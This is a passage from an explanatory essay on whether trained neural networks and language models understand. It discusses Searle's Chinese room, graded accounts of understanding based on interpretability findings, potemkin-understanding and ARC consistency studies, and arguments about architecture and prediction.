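On the dependence and compression accounts, whether a network understands depends only on the finished network, not on how it was produced. If a random number generator happened to produce exactly the weights of the network that learned modular addition, the resulting network would give the same answers by the same short method, so on both accounts it would understand as much as the trained one does. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has said that learning from labelled examples doesn't happen in nature,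 since squirrels don't go to school. Rothschild replies that nature may have found ways to turn its own problems into problems of that form. Their disagreement matters for whether networks are good models of human learning, but on these two accounts it doesn't affect whether a trained network understands anything.

### The Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle published the best-known argument for a stricter requirement in 1980. He imagined a person who knows no Chinese in a room with a rulebook in English. When Chinese writing comes in through a slot, the person looks up the shapes, copies out other shapes as the rules direct, and passes them back. The replies are so good that people outside think they are corresponding with a native speaker. Searle argued that the person understands no Chinese, and that a computer running a program has nothing the person lacks, so running a program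 can't be enough for understanding. He was arguing against what he called strong AI, the view that "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind" (quoted in Bishop, 2021, *Artificial Intelligence Is Stupid and Causal Reasoning Will Not Fix It*).

The systems reply is that the person is only one part of the room, and that the whole system of person, rules and notes understands Chinese. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rulebook, work outdoors, and still not understand any Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that one head would then contain two systems, and that the English speaker's ignorance of Chinese is no evidence about whether the other system understands it.

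The robot reply adds cameras and arms to connect the symbols to the things they stand for. Searle objected that a camera only supplies more symbols. The brain simulator reply supposes that the program copies every nerve cell of a Chinese speaker. Searle imagined the person operating water pipes arranged like those cells, and thought it obvious that neither the person nor the pipes would understand Chinese. But single nerve cells don't understand Chinese either, so he has to explain what a brain has that the pipes lack. He said brains have the right causal powers, but didn't say which powers those are.

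Another reply is that we credit other people with understanding because of how they behave. Searle answered that he was asking what we credit them with, not how we know they have it.

Searle's argument depends on an intuition about a clerk with a book, a picture that is misleading about scale. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion weights for each token, so a clerk doing one multiplication a second would need about 3,300 years to produce a single token. This makes it less obvious that we can tell whether anything in the scene understands by imagining it, though it doesn't refute Searle.

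If Searle is right, his conclusion applies to every program, whether engineers wrote it or gradient descent found it. His argument therefore can't support the complaint that training on statistics is the wrong way to build a mind. Bishop accepts this consequence and rejects the proposal to repair AI by adding causal reasoning, because he thinks no computation can understand anything. Yet he also describes genuine understanding as applying knowledge from one domain seamlessly in another, which we can test.

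Bishop also makes a more specific claim, that a trained network has no internal representation of the relationships between its training examples. The addition network is a counterexample, because its internal representations of the number symbols lie on circles.

Some philosophers who require a connection to the world think training matters. Beckmann and Queloz report an argument by Mollo and Millière that an internal state represents something if it has the function of doing so, and that states acquire functions through a history of selection. Training is a kind of selection, so a trained network can have such states. The randomly generated copy would not have them, even though its weights are identical.

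### Three grades of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz grade understanding by the mechanisms researchers have found inside models. At the lowest grade, which they call conceptual understanding, a model connects different descriptions of the same thing. Their example is a feature (a direction in the activations) in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. Only that bridge produced its strongest responses. When researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge. This shows that the feature influences the output and isn't merely correlated with the bridge.

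The next grade, state-of-the-world understanding, requires a network to link features in ways that match the facts, such as linking Marie Curie to physics. These links may also have to change as the world changes, as the Othello network's internal board does. In a version trained on championship games, the predicted move depended on distant squares that had no effect on whether the move was legal, which suggests that the network's predictions also reflected strategy.

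A model has principled understanding, the highest grade, when it replaces many separate facts with one compact method, as the addition network did. Beckmann and Queloz argue that this network meets the main conditions in recent philosophical accounts of explanatory understanding, because its method is true, unifies many facts, and gives correct answers in new cases.

They are more cautious about language models, which they describe as a "motley mix" of good and bad mechanisms working at the same time. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 combines an estimate of about 92 with separate calculations of the last digits to get 95. In logic problems, researchers found a mechanism that correctly follows the form of an argument, but other mechanisms that respond to its content can override it. Models are therefore less likely to accept a valid argument when its premises are absurd.

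An experiment by Merullo and colleagues suggests that the mechanisms for memorisation and reasoning are partly separable. When they removed the parts of a model that matter only for a few inputs, the model recited less memorised text and got worse at answering factual questions from memory, but largely kept its ability to reason logically.

A model can contain a good mechanism and still not use it for a particular question. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that a model's broad success doesn't justify the kind of trust we place in a person who explains many things from a few principles. They acknowledge that people rely on shortcuts too, but think people can also override them and look for a simpler explanation. People at their best do this, but a fair comparison would have to measure how often.

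### Models that define a concept and misapply it

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) question whether exams designed for people can test models at all. They define an interpretation of a concept as a function that labels every possible example as valid or invalid. Only one interpretation is correct, and people misinterpret a concept in a limited number of ways. For example, someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions can expose the mistake.

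Mancoridis and colleagues define a keystone as a minimal set of questions that no person with a wrong interpretation of a concept could answer entirely correctly. A model might still pass with a wrong interpretation that no person would have. They call this potemkin understanding, after the villages that were only façades.

They tested seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time, and then had to classify examples, generate examples that met given conditions, and edit examples. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote a line that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that it didn't. The table gives the share of wrong answers on concepts the model had defined correctly.

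| Task | All models | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | 28% | 24% | 33% |
| Generate | 40% | 23% | 62% |
| Edit | 40% | 29% | 52% |

The 55% that Mancoridis and colleagues report for classification is double the actual error rate, scaled so that guessing would score 100%. The forum post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* objects that this makes the numbers look worse. The objection is fair for classification, but the post also halves the other two rates, which the researchers had not doubled.

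The post's main objection, which is stronger, is that a correct definition may not be a keystone even for people, because students often memorise definitions they can't apply. Mancoridis and colleagues had no human comparison group and relied on examples of errors they thought no one who understood the concept would make. They did test a stricter keystone that also required several correct classifications, but it only modestly improved the models' results on further questions.

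They also asked models to judge examples the models had just produced. The models contradicted themselves in 11% of cases on average, from about 2% for o3-mini to 32% for GPT-4o. A model with a consistent but wrong idea of a concept would accept its own examples, so these contradictions show a different failure from consistent misunderstanding.

Some wrong answers may have causes other than a lack of understanding. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies a distinction from linguistics between competence (the underlying ability) and performance (its use on a particular occasion). A child may fail a test because of its wording, and a model because of the required answer format. People in experiments often get instructions and practice trials, while models get neither. A failed test, like a passed one, therefore doesn't prove whether the ability is present.

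In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) ran a similar test on newer models using ARC puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 84% to 89% of 400 public puzzles in this form. Beger and colleagues added five tasks for each puzzle: write a program for the rule, judge whether pairs follow it, invent a new pair, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output to a possible input. The three models and two others passed all five tasks on only 21% to 58% of the public puzzles, and on 1% to 8% of 50 new ones.

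Part of this drop is arithmetic, because a solver who passes each task 90% of the time, independently of the others, passes all five only 59% of the time. To separate unreliability from inconsistent understanding, Beger and colleagues took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had already passed all five tasks. GPT-5.4 failed at least once in 25.5% of trials when given each task once, and in 20.2% when given a single task five times. Excluding the task of inventing a pair, the figures were 15.0% and 14.4%. On these puzzles, GPT-5.4 failed mostly because it was unreliable on individual tasks, and switching between tasks added little.

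Beger and colleagues also report that when a model had written a correct program but answered another task wrongly, the program's output matched the answer only 21% of the time. But a correct program's output will differ from a wrong answer almost by definition, so this figure adds little to the error rates. The models mostly ran at low reasoning effort, and there is no formal human study to use as a baseline. Even so, the new puzzles seriously challenge the view that high scores on the original task prove a model has grasped the rules.

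### Can the architecture rule out understanding?

In *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, Bui (2025) argues that neural networks can't genuinely understand anything, however large they are. He calls them static function approximators and compares them to a "sophisticated sponge". He also rejects the common appeal to the universal approximation theorem, which shows that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function. He is right that this theorem doesn't settle the question, because it concerns only outputs. The two skull networks produced the same picture with very different internal organisation, so the theorem can't distinguish them.

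The key step in Bui's argument is the inference that a "static" network is "incapable of understanding". A network's weights are fixed while it is in use, but its activations change. The Othello network updated its internal board after every move using the same weights. A reasoning model also generates intermediate results and uses them in later steps. Bui's conclusion therefore depends on a further premise, that understanding requires lasting changes to the structure itself. That is doubtful, because a person with severe amnesia can understand a conversation without forming any lasting memory of it. Fixed weights limit what a model can permanently learn from experience, but it can still apply what it has already learned.

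*Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (2025) describes several earlier arguments of this type, each of which ruled out only a particular kind of network. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a simple network without a middle layer can't detect whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Suppose the network outputs 1 when *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b* is positive and 0 otherwise, where each input *x* is 0 or 1. Outputting 1 when only one input is on requires *w*₁ + *b* > 0 and *w*₂ + *b* > 0. Outputting 0 when both are off requires *b* ≤ 0. Adding the first two conditions gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* > −*b* ≥ 0, so the network wrongly outputs 1 when both are on.

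With a middle layer, one unit can detect whether at least one input is on and another whether both are, and the output can subtract the second from the first. The proof was correct, but it did not apply to networks with more layers. It also concerned a precisely defined task, and no one can prove such a result about "genuine understanding" until someone defines it.

*Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) argues that language models can explain algorithms they can't reliably carry out, because they use separate pathways for describing a procedure and performing it. One of its premises is that weights alone can't perform symbolic computation, so models have to store patterns instead. The addition network shows that this isn't true in general, since its weights compute sums that weren't in its training data. The paper also concedes that better training, greater scale or cleverer prompts might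 overcome any one of the obstacles it describes alone, but it argues that the obstacles reinforce each other. This makes them difficult to overcome in practice, but it doesn't prove that overcoming them is impossible.

### Where dependence and compression disagree

The addition network does well on the dependence account as long as the questions concern new pairs of numbers. But suppose we ask for 60 + 80 on a clock with 100 positions. A person who understands modular addition will say 40. The network cannot be given this question, because its clock size, 113, is fixed in its weights. It has learned how the answer depends on the two numbers, but not how it depends on the size of the clock.

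The network does better on the compression account, but it compresses the data only if we count the method and ignore the rest of the weights. A full table of the 12,769 answers takes up about 87,000 bits, while the method, with its five clocks, fits into a few lines. The network's 200,000 weights, written out in full, would take up more space than the table.

A complete table would get every pair right, so you couldn't tell it was a table by asking about pairs. Under the compression account, it still understands nothing. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined such a table for conversation, now known as Blockhead. Real language models can't work this way, because with a vocabulary of 64,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁸⁰ possible sequences of 100 tokens, far more than any machine could store.

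The two accounts disagree more sharply about planetary orbits. A hundred observed positions of a planet have 200 coordinates. If we know the star's mass, an ellipse reduces them to four numbers: its size, its shape, its orientation, and where on it the planet starts. Newton's laws also need four numbers, two for the planet's starting position and two for its velocity. So Newton's description of undisturbed orbits is hardly shorter than Kepler's, and the network that fitted ellipses passes the compression test. It does worse on the dependence account, because it represented the force less precisely and would probably mispredict the orbit after a collision. A defender of compression can reply that Newton's laws become the shorter description once the data include collisions, tides and falling apples. But then whether the network understands orbits depends on data it never received.

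Language models compress text very well. The billion-weight model described earlier has a loss of 2.25 per token, or about 3.2 bits, compared with the 16 or so bits needed to pick out one of 64,000 tokens. At 16 bits per weight, the total saving equals the size of the model after about 1.3 billion tokens. But much of that saving comes from spelling, grammar and stock phrases, so a model can compress well and still fail the dependence test on planetary forces, as three language models did.

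The dependence account is more useful for deciding whether to rely on a model when circumstances change, because we can work out from it what to test. We have to apply it one subject at a time, though, and a good result in arithmetic doesn't carry over to law.

### From "trained to predict" to "only predicts"

Training a language model to predict text doesn't rule out its having other abilities that help it do so. Critics sometimes argue that predicting text is all the model does, because that is what developers train it to do. They are right about the outputs of a base model, which are always probabilities for the next token.

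We can't infer everything a process's products can do from what the process selects for. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, yet people prove theorems, and some take vows of celibacy.

But the comparison fails, partly because natural selection gives much coarser feedback than gradient descent. An organism either leaves descendants or doesn't, while gradient descent adjusts every weight at every step. We should therefore expect a network's abilities to be tied more closely to its training objective than ours are to reproduction. Beckmann and Queloz even claim that a model never learns a distinction that doesn't help it predict. That may be too strong, since the network trained on hidden states also carried information about the future beyond the next symbol.

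People also learn a great deal during their lives, beyond what they inherit through natural selection. The human genome has about three billion letters, far too few to specify the roughly hundred trillion connections in a brain. Mathematics comes from learning and culture, which selection made possible but didn't produce directly. A language model, by contrast, gets most of its knowledge from training.

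Perhaps the most important difference is that natural selection had no mathematics to copy, whereas a language model's training text contains a lot of it. A model that solves a problem may therefore have learned a general method or may be adapting worked examples. This doubt does not apply to the addition network, because its training data contained only sums and their answers, with no sines or cosines.
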